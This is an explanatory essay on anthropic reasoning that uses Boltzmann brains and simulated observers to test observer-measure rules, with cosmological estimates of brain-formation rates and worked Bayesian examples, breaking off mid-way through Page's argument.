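# Boltzmann brains and simulated observers as tests of anthropic reasoning

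## What is an observer measure, and why test it on Boltzmann brains and simulations?

Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence that depends on who is observing. Astronomers can only live on a planet that has life, so finding life on their own planet does little to show that life is common elsewhere. An observer measure is a general rule for handling such evidence. It assigns a weight to each observer in a possible world, and these weights determine the probability that you are any given observer if that world is the real one.

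Philosophers and cosmologists have proposed several such rules, which mostly agree in everyday cases but disagree in strange ones. Two of the hardest cases concern observers whose apparent past may be false. A Boltzmann brain is an observer formed by a random fluctuation in matter or radiation near equilibrium, the state of greatest disorder, so it remembers a past that never happened. A simulated observer is a conscious being whose mind and surroundings a machine computes, in another world or a later age. Some theories imply that one kind or the other vastly outnumbers ordinary observers, who evolved in the aftermath of the Big Bang. Anyone who takes such a theory seriously has to work out what it implies about their own situation.

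### Evidence in a very large world

In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how anyone could test a theory of a very large universe. If space is infinite, as the standard Big Bang theory implies for a flat or open universe of the simplest shape, it contains infinitely many black holes. Black holes evaporate by emitting random radiation, which has a minute chance of forming any physical object, including a human brain in a particular state. Random collisions of molecules in a gas cloud could do the same, so the argument does not depend on black holes. With infinitely many trials, a brain in any given state is certain to form somewhere, so every observation a human could make is made by some observer.

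Bayes's rule shows the damage. For a theory T and a piece of evidence E it reads:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Here P(T) is your credence, or degree of belief, in the theory before you take the evidence into account. P(E | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. P(E) is the average of the likelihoods over all the theories you are considering, weighted by your credence in each. A theory gains credence if its likelihood is above that average and loses credence if it is below.

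Bostrom's example is the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which telescopes measure at about 2.7 kelvin. Suppose the temperature is 2.7 kelvin on theory T1 and 3.1 on theory T2, and space is infinite on both. Some observers would measure 2.7 even on T2, because they are deluded brains or live in unusual regions where a fluctuation has changed the local temperature. If the evidence is "someone observes 2.7 kelvin", its likelihood is 1 on both theories, so the measurement gives you no reason to prefer either.

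Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine had already argued that evidence never strictly contradicts a theory taken alone, because a scientist can always adjust some background assumption. Bostrom's conundrum goes further, because if the argument held, evidence could not even make one theory of a very large world more probable than another. Once astronomers had established that the universe is infinite, further astronomical research would be pointless. The same would hold for every other science, since the argument does not depend on the theory's subject. Restricting the evidence to accurate observations does not help much, because chance would also assemble real thermometers and laboratories around some of the brains. Perhaps only structures as large as superclusters of galaxies would be exempt from this problem.

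Bostrom regards this conclusion as absurd and blames it on describing the evidence as "someone observes 2.7 kelvin". Cosmologists know more specifically that *they* observe 2.7 kelvin. Almost every competent astronomer gets that reading on T1, and almost none do on T2. If you reason as though you were an observer picked at random, your own reading is far more likely on T1, so it counts as evidence for T1, as cosmologists ordinarily assume.

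The repair depends on Bostrom's assumption that for every observation by a freak observer, there are trillions upon trillions by regular observers who see their surroundings correctly, so the possibility of being a freak is too remote to matter. Boltzmann brains and simulated people are useful tests because either could make that assumption false, and a rule that works while odd observers are rare may lead to bizarre conclusions once they are the majority.

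### The terms and the rules

An observer here is any being with conscious experience, whatever its body is made of. This definition leaves some borderline cases unclear, but the cosmologist Sean Carroll points out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that this seldom matters, because on almost any cosmological model and any reasonable physical criterion for a conscious brain, Boltzmann brains make up either nearly all observers or nearly none.

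Lifespans differ, and a brain that lasts a second should perhaps not count for as much as a person who lives for eighty years. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom therefore counts observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience:

observer-moments in a life = length of the life / length of one moment

He imagines a man with no lasting memory who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any time the man should give credence 2/3 to being in the first room. The answer is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or an hour, provided its length is the same for everyone. *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* (2015) uses the same weighting to draw predictions from cosmological theories. Its rule is that we should see what a typical observer, weighted by life span, sees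 in a typical universe.

An observer measure in its general form gives observer (or observer-moment) *i* a weight *w*ᵢ:

P(you are *i* | T) = *w*ᵢ / (sum of the weights of all observers in T)

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but Bostrom mentions that clearer or more intense moments of experience could get more weight, or that the weights could come from quantum theory. With any weights, the resulting probabilities are self-locating credences, meaning degrees of belief about who, where or when you are. Bostrom stresses that they don't imply a physical lottery that assigned souls to bodies.

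Your evidence is everything you now experience and seem to remember. Your duplicates are the other observers with exactly the same evidence, so none of you can tell which one you are.

The reference class is the set of observers among whom you treat yourself as a random member. If R(T) is the number of its members in the world that T describes, each member gets the same share:

P(you are *i* | T) = 1 / R(T) if *i* is in the class, and 0 otherwise

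Bostrom's own rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption or SSA, tells you to reason as if you were such a random member of the class within the actual world. It turns a count of observers into a likelihood:

P(E | T) = (members of the class in T who have evidence E) / R(T)

Suppose a fair coin decides the beard colors of three people in three rooms. Heads gives two black beards and one white, and tails gives one black and two white. You look in a mirror and see a black beard. Under SSA, the likelihood of this is 2/3 given heads and 1/3 given tails, so your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The reasoning about the two temperatures works the same way.

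SSA is incomplete without a reference class. If the class contains only your duplicates, everyone in it has your evidence by definition, so the likelihood is 1 on any theory that contains at least one of them. T1 and T2 then have equal likelihoods again, and Bostrom rejects the choice for that reason. He concludes that a workable class must include some people who see things that you do not. In a 2008 paper whose abstract appears in Bostrom's online *Preprint archive*, Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin define the ideal class as all observers with identical information, but they form it before an experiment. The outcomes then split the class into groups, and the relative sizes of the groups give the probabilities.

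In these examples the theories hold the total number of observers fixed, or the total plays no part. The Self-Indication Assumption, or SIA, applies when theories differ on how many there are. It gives a theory extra weight in proportion to the number N(T) of observers in it who could be you:

P(T | you exist) is proportional to P(T) × N(T)

Bostrom, who opposes SIA, thinks that Dennis Dieks proposed it first and that several others reached it independently. Another of Bostrom's coin-toss examples shows how SSA and SIA differ. If the coin lands heads, two people are created in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, only one person is created, with a black beard. The rooms are dark at first. Under SSA, a person in the dark has credence 1/2 in heads, since the coin is fair. Under SIA the credence is 2/3, because heads produces twice as many people.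 Then the lights go on, and the person sees that their beard is black. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA now gives heads 1/3, while updating from SIA's 2/3 gives 1/2. Bostrom also arrives at 1/2, but without SIA. He lets the reference class change when a person's information changes, so someone who knows their beard colour is no longer in the same class as people still in the dark.

The last rule, indifference among duplicates, concerns one world at a time. It divides your credence equally among all the observers in that world who share your evidence. If there are *n* of them, then:

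P(you are *i* | T, E) = 1 / *n* for each duplicate *i*

### From Boltzmann's fluctuation to a single brain

The first test case, Boltzmann brains, grew out of a dispute about heat. Ludwig Boltzmann explained that a state has high entropy, a measure of disorder, if a great many microscopic arrangements of its particles look the same from outside. Entropy tends to rise because most arrangements are disordered. It can also fall by chance, and in suitable units the probability of a fall of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS). Doubling the fall squares this exponential factor, so a factor of one in a million becomes one in a trillion.

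In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a bounded mechanical system, left long enough, returns as close as you like to its starting state. Ernst Zermelo used the theorem to argue against Boltzmann that entropy cannot always rise. Carroll describes two of Boltzmann's replies. One was that the universe began in a very improbable state, which is close to what physicists believe now. The other was that the universe is infinitely old and in equilibrium as a whole, and that we live in the aftermath of one of its rare fluctuations. Most of such a universe is lifeless, and nobody is in those parts to observe them. Carroll calls this arguably the first anthropic argument in modern science. In an 1895 paper, Boltzmann credited the idea to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz". Discover's *A Glimpse Into Boltzmann's Actual Brain* reprints the passage.

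The astronomer Arthur Eddington identified a problem with Boltzmann's idea in 1931. Boltzmann had imagined ordered regions the size of our galaxy, but observers need much smaller ones, and small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones. A fluctuation universe that contains observers should therefore be as disorganized as their existence permits, but ours is more ordered than that.

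Richard Feynman, lecturing to first-year students at Caltech, restated the objection as a prediction. Suppose you look into one part of a box of mixed black and white molecules and find the two colours separated. If chance separated them, the most likely fluctuation is one that separated the colours only in that part, so when you look at the rest "we will find it mixed up". The same prediction holds each time you look at a new part, however much order you have already found. Astronomers keep pointing telescopes at new parts of the sky and finding galaxies, so Feynman concluded that the universe is not a fluctuation.

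In *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time*, the cosmologist Andreas Albrecht supposed that all you know is that you are sitting in a room that has existed for at least an hour. The likeliest fluctuation that fits this is a room surrounded by chaos, which destroys it as soon as the hour is up. Two years later, Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo took the argument further in *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004). On this reasoning, the likeliest fluctuation that fits everything you know is your brain alone, complete with "memories" of astronomical data, which forms briefly out of chaos and dissolves back into it. They called this reasoning "utterly solipsistic" and referred readers to a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler for an earlier discussion.

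A random fluctuation is far more likely to produce a brain with a picture of an orderly universe than to produce the universe itself. The probability of a fluctuation depends on the fall in entropy, and arranging one brain takes a far smaller fall than arranging all the stars that the brain seems to remember. Carroll gave this explanation in reply to George Musser, who had commented on Carroll's Preposterous Universe blog post *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains* that the picture should be as complex as the thing it depicts. Carroll replied that the probability depends on entropy rather than complexity.

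When Albrecht and Sorbo replaced the room with a brain, they changed more than the size of the fluctuation. Feynman's test works because a new look at the sky can contradict the fluctuation theory. But a brain that formed a moment ago with false memories of a thousand successful observations has, for that moment, the same experiences as an astronomer who really made them. Few cosmologists would now defend Boltzmann's eternal equilibrium, but modern theories also allow such brains. If the universe's accelerating expansion continues forever, it will leave nearly empty space, and *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) describes how complex structures would still emerge from that vacuum at a tiny but nonzero rate. How many brains this would produce is a question for physics.

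### Simulated observers and a toy comparison

Simulated observers would come from engineering instead of chance. Bostrom sketches one way to make them in a note to *Observation Selection Theory*: catalogue how each type of neuron works, map one person's brain in enough detail, and run the network on a powerful computer. If the mind depends only on the computation the brain carries out, the result is a conscious person with the original's memories. Such people complicate the counting, since a mind on faster hardware has more experience per hour and so, arguably, more observer-moments. They can also lead long and coherent lives, whereas most Boltzmann brains would have at best a brief, muddled experience, and this difference matters for anthropic rules. Bostrom's simulation argument concerns how many simulated people there might be.

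Three invented theories let us compare the rules with simple arithmetic. The theories start with equal credence, all their observers last equally long, and the numbers are chosen for convenience.

| Theory | Ordinary observers | Added observers | Total | Observers with your evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1 billion Boltzmann brains | 1,000,001,000 | 2,000 |
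| S | 1,000 | 1 billion simulated people | 1,000,001,000 | 1,000,001,000 |

In every theory, the 1,000 ordinary observers have your evidence. In Theory B, 1,000 of the brains happen to have it too, and the other 999,999,000 have disordered experiences. In Theory S, all the simulated people have it.

Two questions arise. One is which theory you should believe, given your evidence. The other is which observer you are if a particular theory is true: on Theory B, whether you are one of the 1,000 ordinary people or one of the 1,000 brains that share their evidence, and on Theory S, whether you are one of the 1,000 or one of the billion. Your overall credence in being a particular observer in a particular world combines the two answers:

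P(T and you are *i* | E) = P(T | E) × P(you are *i* | T, E)

The rules differ in which factors they affect. SIA changes only the first, through the weight it gives to each theory. Indifference among duplicates fixes only the second. SSA affects both through the reference class. If someone leaves Boltzmann brains out of the class, they change the likelihood of their evidence on Theory B and also rule out being a Boltzmann brain on that theory.

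## When would Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers?

How many Boltzmann brains a universe produces depends on how often they form and on how much space and time they have to form in:

N(brains) = Γ × V × t

Here Γ is the number of Boltzmann brains that form per unit of volume per unit of time, V is the volume of space, and t is how long the universe lasts. Γ is so small that probably no Boltzmann brain has formed anywhere in the observable universe since the Big Bang. In some cosmological models, t is so large that Boltzmann brains form anyway and far outnumber all ordinary observers. Carroll compares the two situations with a rough estimate that doesn't require a detailed theory of what a brain is.

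### The entropy cost of a brain

The estimate concerns the far future, when the stars have burned out and matter has thinned to almost nothing. A faint bath of radiation remains, at a temperature T of about 10^−33 electronvolts, or roughly 10^−29 kelvin. Carroll treats it as a gas of photons and gravitons, the particles of light and gravity. The entropy of such a gas is about equal to the number of particles in it, and each particle has an energy of about T. To build a brain whose mass is equivalent to an energy M, chance must take M/T particles out of the gas, so the entropy falls by:

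ΔS = M / T

Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which together weigh about a gram. Each has an energy of about 10^9 electronvolts, so M is about 6 × 10^32 electronvolts and ΔS is about 10^66. Since the probability of a fluctuation is proportional to e^(−ΔS), the rate Γ is about e^(−10^66).

A Boltzmann brain would form slowly. Now and then two unusually energetic photons collide and make a particle and its antiparticle, which normally annihilate each other. Very rarely, many such collisions happen close together and the particles survive long enough to combine. Carroll argues that a typical brain would form as the time-reverse of its decay, so if it takes ages to freeze and crumble in empty space, it would also take ages to assemble.

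Carroll then imagines two universes, each the size of the region we can observe. The short-lived one lasts about as long as ours has so far. The long-lived one lasts for its recurrence time, which is roughly how long a system with a maximum entropy of 10^122 takes to return close to an earlier state. Both contain the same ordinary observers, because they live only in the aftermath of the Big Bang. There are at least 10^11 of them, the number of people who have ever lived on Earth. As an upper limit, he allows 10^100 observers for each of 10^24 stars, which leaves room for advanced civilizations that simulate conscious people.

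| Universe | Lifetime in seconds | Ordinary observers | Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 10^18 | 10^11 to 10^124 | about e^(−10^66), so effectively none |
| Long-lived | e^(10^122) | 10^11 to 10^124 | about e^(10^122) |

In the toy comparison, Theory B had a million brains for every ordinary observer. In Carroll's long-lived universe, the ratio is about e^(10^122), even with the largest estimate of ordinary observers.

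The definition of a brain hardly matters here because the exponents are so far apart. The range from 10^11 to 10^124 is only e^25 to e^285 in powers of e, and measuring the lifetime in years instead of seconds lowers the exponent 10^122 by about 17. Cosmologist Don Page's *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) uses a full kilogram, the rough mass of a human brain, and gets an entropy cost of 10^69. For the cost to reach 10^122, an observer would need to weigh about as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe. Brains therefore dominate if the universe's lifetime is well above e^(10^66), in almost any units, and are negligible if it is well below. The definition matters only if the lifetime is near that value.

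On Earth, natural selection makes brains far more easily than chance does, but only because the low entropy of the early universe has left our surroundings far from equilibrium. In a universe that has already reached equilibrium, chance would have to produce a whole biosphere before natural selection could make brains, and that requires a far larger drop in entropy than producing a single brain directly.

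### Why the standard cosmological model may qualify

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry that Boltzmann brains might outnumber ordinary observers. A universe that eventually collapsed would end long before a Boltzmann brain could form, and in one that expanded forever, matter would thin out until nothing was left to make brains from. In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion is accelerating, and several independent methods have since confirmed it. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small, constant energy density, called vacuum energy or the cosmological constant, which is part of the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM. If this density is constant, the universe will approach de Sitter space, which is empty apart from the vacuum energy and expands at a constant exponential rate.

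De Sitter space surrounds every observer with a horizon, in our case about 10 billion light-years away. Light from beyond it never arrives, because the space in between expands too fast. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking showed that black hole horizons give off radiation, and soon afterwards he and Gary Gibbons found that de Sitter horizons do too. A particle detector in otherwise empty space would register a temperature of about 10^−33 electronvolts. This radiation is the bath in Carroll's estimate, and it makes the far future resemble the eternal warm equilibrium that Boltzmann imagined.

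The accelerating expansion has been observed. The horizon temperature is far too low to measure, but it is a standard result of quantum theory in curved spacetime. The assumption that the vacuum energy will stay constant forever is an extrapolation, which Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026) call "plausible but not certain" in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*. Sidan A, Banks and Fischler (2026), in *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies*, think the evidence still points to a de Sitter future, despite some recent claims to the contrary.

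A warm horizon does not guarantee brains, because disturbances can escape through it. According to quantum field theory, each horizon-sized region loses its disturbances in roughly the time the universe takes to expand by a sizeable factor, about 10 billion years. It then settles into the vacuum state. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind argued that quantum gravity changes this. Their argument has three steps:

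1. The horizon has an entropy proportional to its area, about 10^122 for the measured vacuum energy. If this entropy counts quantum states, the region inside has a state space of finite dimension, about e^(10^122).
2. Under an idea called horizon complementarity, a description of the region inside the horizon is a complete description of the universe. Whatever seems to lie beyond is information encoded on the horizon itself, so a disturbance has nowhere to go. The horizon absorbs it and eventually sends it back.
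3. A closed quantum system with a finite-dimensional state space and unchanging laws obeys a version of Poincaré's recurrence theorem. It never settles down completely, and given enough time it fluctuates into all kinds of ordered states.

If this is right and the vacuum energy lasts, ΛCDM describes the kind of long-lived universe Carroll discusses. Gibbons and Hawking's entropy is widely accepted, but horizon complementarity and the claim that this entropy measures the size of the state space are both conjectures about a theory of quantum gravity that no one has yet worked out.

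### Whether anything happens in the vacuum

Carroll's estimate treats the vacuum like a gas, whose molecules keep moving even in equilibrium and occasionally fall into an ordered pattern. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, deny that the quantum vacuum works this way. The vacuum state is stationary, meaning that its properties do not change over time. On this account, "quantum fluctuations" in the vacuum are the scattered results that repeated measurements would give. Similarly, if you repeatedly measured the position of an electron in an atom's lowest energy state, you would find it in different places, but nothing changes while nobody measures it.

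Their argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function is all there is. On that view, an event happens only when the wave function splits into branches with different outcomes. A split increases entropy, so it can't occur in a region whose entropy is already at its maximum. Even a detector placed in de Sitter space would come to equilibrium with the radiation and then stop changing. A measurement of the vacuum would have a nonzero probability of finding a brain, but the vacuum contains nothing to make the measurement, so the rate of brain formation is zero however long the universe lasts.

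The argument requires the region to reach the vacuum state and stay there. That is plausible if the state space is infinite-dimensional, as it would be if our vacuum were one of several and another had zero energy. String theory suggests many vacua, but whether any of them has zero energy is an open question. If the state space is finite-dimensional, Boddy and colleagues accept the recurrence argument and call the problem "potentially very real".

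The physicist Seth Lloyd challenged the claim that nothing happens in a stationary state. He used the decoherent-histories approach to quantum mechanics, which assigns ordinary probabilities to alternative sequences of events as long as they don't interfere with each other. His example was an oscillator, the quantum version of a weight on a spring, in its lowest energy state. If you describe it by its energy, nothing ever changes. But Lloyd found another set of states, each of which turns into the next after a fixed interval. The histories built from these states don't interfere either, and in them the weight swings back and forth. You could similarly describe the de Sitter vacuum using histories in which brains form.

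Boddy and colleagues reply that this test is too lenient. If appearing in some allowed history were enough for existence, the number of observers in the universe would depend on which histories a physicist chose to write down. Carroll adds that brains would then be inevitable in almost every cosmological model, even in flat space with no vacuum energy and no temperature. Boddy and colleagues instead propose drawing an objective line between a system and its environment and counting only true branching, but they offer this as a conjecture.

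*The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations* notes that Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, who both support many worlds, disagree on whether a stationary state means that nothing happens. Bohmian mechanics, the paper's own theory, gives a definite answer because its particles or fields have exact configurations at all times, guided by the wave function. In an atom's lowest energy state, the electron stands still. Everything in the late universe freezes in the same way, and a frozen brain can't think. But if space is extremely large, matter might freeze somewhere in the exact arrangement of a brain with memories. If a motionless arrangement can count as an observer, that observer would last forever.

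Page counts the kind of fluctuation that Boddy and colleagues exclude. His "brief brains" exist only for a moment, as vacuum fluctuations, and disappear again. He supposes that the matter of a one-kilogram brain must separate from the corresponding antimatter by about the brain's own width, 30 centimeters. The cost is then a quantity that physicists call action, divided by Planck's constant:

(1 kg × speed of light × 0.3 m) / ħ ≈ 10^42

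The rate is therefore about e^(−10^42), compared with e^(−10^69) for a lasting brain of the same mass. Brief brains would outnumber ordinary observers once the volume of spacetime exceeded about e^(10^42) times the part where ordinary observers live. Only a tiny fraction of brief brains would be conscious, but in a large enough universe they would still be the majority of observers. On Page's numbers, the critical lifetime is therefore much shorter than for lasting brains, though still extremely long. If nothing happens in a stationary vacuum, brief brains do not occur there either. Page also lists the possibility that quantum field theory does not apply to brains as a way to avoid the problem.

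### Universes that end or repeat in time

Even if brains can form, the universe may not give them time to. Our vacuum could be unstable, with a lower-energy state available. In that case a small bubble of the new vacuum will form at some point and spread at almost the speed of light, and ordinary chemistry will be impossible inside it. The difficulty is that the space between bubbles keeps growing. If H is the eventual expansion rate and λ is the number of bubbles that form per unit of volume and time, the volume that no bubble has reached changes in the long run as:

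unconverted volume ∝ e^(3Ht) × e^(−(4π/3)(λ/H³)t)

The volume of the old vacuum is proportional to the growth of space multiplied by the chance that a given place has not yet decayed. This volume shrinks only if the decay rate λ is greater than 9H⁴/4π. Below that rate it grows forever, and the number of Boltzmann brains grows without limit.

If vacuum decay is what keeps Boltzmann brains from outnumbering ordinary observers, Page calculates that the present half-life of the universe could be at most 19 billion years, with at least a one in a hundred billion chance of destruction each year. The decay rate would also have to lie between about e^(−563) and e^(−556) in the natural units of quantum gravity, a narrow window that he thinks would require "unnatural fine tuning". Carroll is more open to the idea because measurements of the Higgs boson leave room for a vacuum that decays on about this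 timescale, though particle physics has not yet settled the matter. Page's limit also depends on counting brains throughout all of the expanding space. Counting only those in the region one observer could reach would allow much slower decay.

In the 2026 proposal by Carroll and colleagues, the universe repeats. They accept the finite state space, which usually makes the problem worst, and look for a loophole in the recurrence argument. Picture the quantum state as a set of clock hands, one for each energy level, each turning at a speed set by its energy. If the speeds have no simple relation to one another, the hands come back close to their starting positions only after an immensely long time, and brains form and decay in the meantime. But if every speed is a whole-number multiple of some small frequency ω, all the hands return exactly at the same moment, after a period of:

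T* = 2π / ω

They simulated a small example with 111 dimensions, divided into groups of 1, 10 and 100 to represent states of low, medium and high entropy. The energies were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The system started in the one-dimensional group. Its entropy rose nearly to the maximum and stayed there, with small dips, until the end of the period, when it dropped to its starting value. In the full-scale version, each such drop would be a Big Bang, and most observers would live in its aftermath.

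The period must be short enough that Boltzmann brains don't outnumber ordinary observers. Using the same production rate as before, Carroll and colleagues find that it must lie between about 10^10 years and e^(10^66) years. The lower limit assumes that the smallest energy gap is no larger than the energy of a photon whose wavelength is the size of the horizon. If Page's brief brains counted, the upper limit would fall to about e^(10^42) years. A simple estimate of the actual period, based on dividing some large energy by the number of states, gives e^(10^122) years, which is far too long. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many levels could share the same energy, which would make the gaps much wider. They acknowledge that they can't explain why the energies should be whole-number multiples or why the universe should start with such low entropy, and that they don't yet know how to translate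 their quantum state into a spacetime.

Sidan A and colleagues question a different premise, that the laws governing de Sitter space stay the same over time. The recurrence theorem depends on this premise, and they see no real argument for it. In one of their models the laws keep changing at random, and the universe has the right entropy but no recurrences. This may not prevent Boltzmann brains, because Carroll's argument requires only that a local region pass through all its possible states, and random changes might allow that too. Another of their models avoids this problem. In it, each de Sitter universe sits inside a black hole in a larger universe and dissolves long before any recurrence. Nobody inside could find out in advance whether their universe would dissolve.

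They also argue that recurrences are unobservable even in principle. A reliable detector must be large, and even the largest known clusters of galaxies would collapse into black holes within 10^20 to 10^30 years. Carroll and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of this argument, reply that a count of observers includes those that no outside instrument could detect. They concede that a careful analysis might show a true observer requires a larger fluctuation than they assumed.

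All these estimates assume a standard way of weighting the possible states of the universe, under which equilibrium is overwhelmingly typical. In his doctoral thesis, *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, Gryb (2025) objects that this weighting treats two states as different even if they differ only in the overall size of the universe, which nobody could observe. When he removes the duplication, the weighting changes with time. In his model of particles under Newtonian gravity, smooth arrangements are typical early on and clumped ones later. Brains are clumps, so Gryb suggests they are much more likely to form in star systems, where gravity has already gathered matter, than as fluctuations in a smooth early universe. He calls the argument promising but in need of more detailed analysis. That analysis would have to cover the nearly empty late universe, where Carroll's estimate puts almost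 all of the brains.

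## Does an orderly world count against a theory full of Boltzmann brains?

Suppose the theory's physics does allow Boltzmann brains to form, and they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Because they form by chance, nearly all of them would have only a brief muddle of sensations. But you seem to be reading a sentence and to remember yesterday. The likelihood argument treats this orderly experience as evidence against the theory, because the theory made it very improbable that you would have it. Critics reply that the theory made it nearly certain that *someone* would have it, and that we can't expect a theory to do more.

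### Proportion

The philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, give the argument an exact form with a principle they call Proportion. It concerns prior credences, which a reasonable person would have before taking any evidence into account, even the evidence of being human. For any property F, and any theory T on which the total lifetime of all observers is finite:

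P(you are F | T) = expected value, given T, of (observer-time spent being F / total observer-time)

Observer-time is the sum of the lengths of observers' lives, so long lives count for more, as they do when Bostrom counts observer-moments. The formula uses an expected value because a theory may give only probabilities for how much observer-time F takes up. If, under T, F is equally likely to take up 10% or 30% of observer-time, your prior probability of being F is 20%. Proportion is a version of SSA with every observer in the reference class. Dorr and Arntzenius ask what should count as an observer instead of asking, as Bostrom does, which reference class to use.

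They first apply the principle to a case they call Measuring a Parameter. Two theories agree that the universe is finite but has a vast population. They disagree about a physical constant, which is 34.31 on the first theory and 34.59 on the second. Observers in many places measure it with the same fairly reliable experiment. About 1/20 of them get the result 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1/1000 if the second is. You run the experiment and get 34.31. The ratio of the likelihoods is:

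(1/20) / (1/1000) = 50

Your result therefore multiplies the odds on the first theory by 50. (The accepted manuscript of the chapter has "twenty times", which does not match its own fractions, but the argument does not depend on the difference.) If the evidence were only that *somebody* got 34.31, it would favor neither theory, as with Bostrom's two temperatures.

The same difference matters in ordinary life. Suppose you and 20 friends fill a hotel with 21 rooms. You remember from the brochure that either 20 of the rooms are red or only one is, and you think the two equally likely. You pick a room at random and find it is red. "Someone has a red room" is true either way, but "I have a red room" raises your credence that most rooms are red from 1/2 to 20/21.

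Brains or No Brains applies Proportion to cosmology. Its two theories are much alike, except that Brains predicts an enormous but finite number of observers who fluctuate into existence after the universe has run down, while No Brains includes some mechanism that prevents this. A few of the brains have false memories of a world like ours, but almost all spend their short lives in unpleasant confusion. Your evidence is that you are sitting in a comfortable room with a cup of tea. Experiences like that make up a far smaller share of observer-time on Brains than on No Brains, so by Proportion, your experience is strong evidence for No Brains.

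This doesn't settle which theory to believe, because No Brains may deserve a lower prior. If its mechanism is an addition with no other motivation, the theory is less simple, and Dorr and Arntzenius think simpler theories deserve more credence. The choice then depends on whether No Brains loses enough simplicity to cancel its advantage in likelihood.

### How the reference class changes the verdict

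In the toy comparison, all 1,000 observers on Theory A have your evidence. On Theory B, the 1,000 ordinary observers have it too, along with 1,000 of the billion Boltzmann brains. All the observers live equally long, so shares of observer-time are the same as shares of observers. With everyone in the class, SSA gives:

P(E | A) = 1,000 / 1,000 = 1

P(E | B) = 2,000 / 1,000,001,000 ≈ 0.000002

If you start with equal credence in A and B and leave Theory S aside, your credence in B falls from one half to about two in a million. Other reference classes give other results:

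| Reference class | Members on A | Members on B | Likelihood on B | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All observers | 1,000 | 1,000,001,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |
| Observers with your evidence, plus one in a thousand of the disordered brains | 1,000 | 1,001,999 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Only observers with your evidence | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Only ordinary observers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |

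The likelihood on A is 1 in every row. B is penalized only when the class includes members who see something different from what you see. A class of only your duplicates has no such members, so it puts no penalty on B, which is why Bostrom rejected that choice. Leaving out all the Boltzmann brains also removes the penalty here, because every ordinary observer in the example has your evidence.

The 1,000 brains that are your duplicates raise B's likelihood slightly, so they don't contribute to the penalty. The forum post *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* argues that you may leave them out of your reference class because you have evidence they lack. A brain that congealed by chance has never had causal contact with Barack Obama, so, on a common view of meaning, it can't have beliefs about him. But leaving out only the duplicates would reduce B's likelihood to 1,000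 in a billion, half what it was. To rescue the theory, you would have to leave out the disordered brains as well.

Dorr and Arntzenius admit that some definitions of "observer" lead to absurd conclusions. If only five-toed bipeds count as observers, no evidence could lower your confidence that you have five toes. If rocks count, the fact that you are alive is strong evidence that the universe contains few rocks. They judge definitions by such results, much as philosophers judge definitions of simplicity, and accept that some cases will stay unclear.

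They also show that the problem disappears for *new* evidence. Suppose you already have evidence E, and then learn more, so that your evidence becomes E⁺. Proportion implies:

new odds of T₁ against T₂ = old odds × (expected ratio of E⁺-time to E-time on T₁) / (the same ratio on T₂)

Here E-time is the observer-time of everyone with evidence E. The result doesn't depend on how we define an observer, provided that everyone with E or E⁺ counts as one. This is why physicists can interpret a new experiment without deciding whether lizards or Boltzmann brains belong in the reference class. The orderliness of your experience is different, because you have never been without it. To ask how it bears on a theory, you have to imagine not yet knowing it, and the reference class determines who you could then turn out to be.

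Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, choose the narrowest class to avoid arbitrary decisions, such as whether Neanderthals are enough like us to count. They hold that an observer should reason as a random member of the set with exactly the same beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. Your present evidence then has a likelihood of 1 on both theories, but the theories still make different predictions about what comes next. On Theory B, half of the observers with your evidence are brains, and the surroundings of nearly all of those will dissolve almost at once. Still being in your room a minute from now is therefore about twice as probable on A as on B. With the ratios that cosmologists discuss, the factor would be astronomical. However, a brain that formed a moment ago could have a false memory of waiting out the minute, so the test works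 only if your memory is reliable.

### Page's Bayesian argument

Page's *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) uses the wide class. It replies to Carroll, who rejects brain-dominated theories because believing them would undermine the reasons for believing them. Page accepts this objection but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject these theories.

His model counts kinds of observation. Ordinary observers can have any of N_O orderly observations, and there are also N_D disordered ones, which only Boltzmann brains have. On the theory without brains, each orderly observation occurs *n* times. On the theory with brains, chance adds *p* further occurrences of every observation, orderly or not. If you have one particular orderly observation, its likelihoods are:

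P(E | no brains) = 1 / N_O

P(E | brains) = (n + p) / ((n + p) × N_O + p × N_D)

Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which your observation favors the theory without brains:

1 + (p × N_D) / ((n + p) × N_O)

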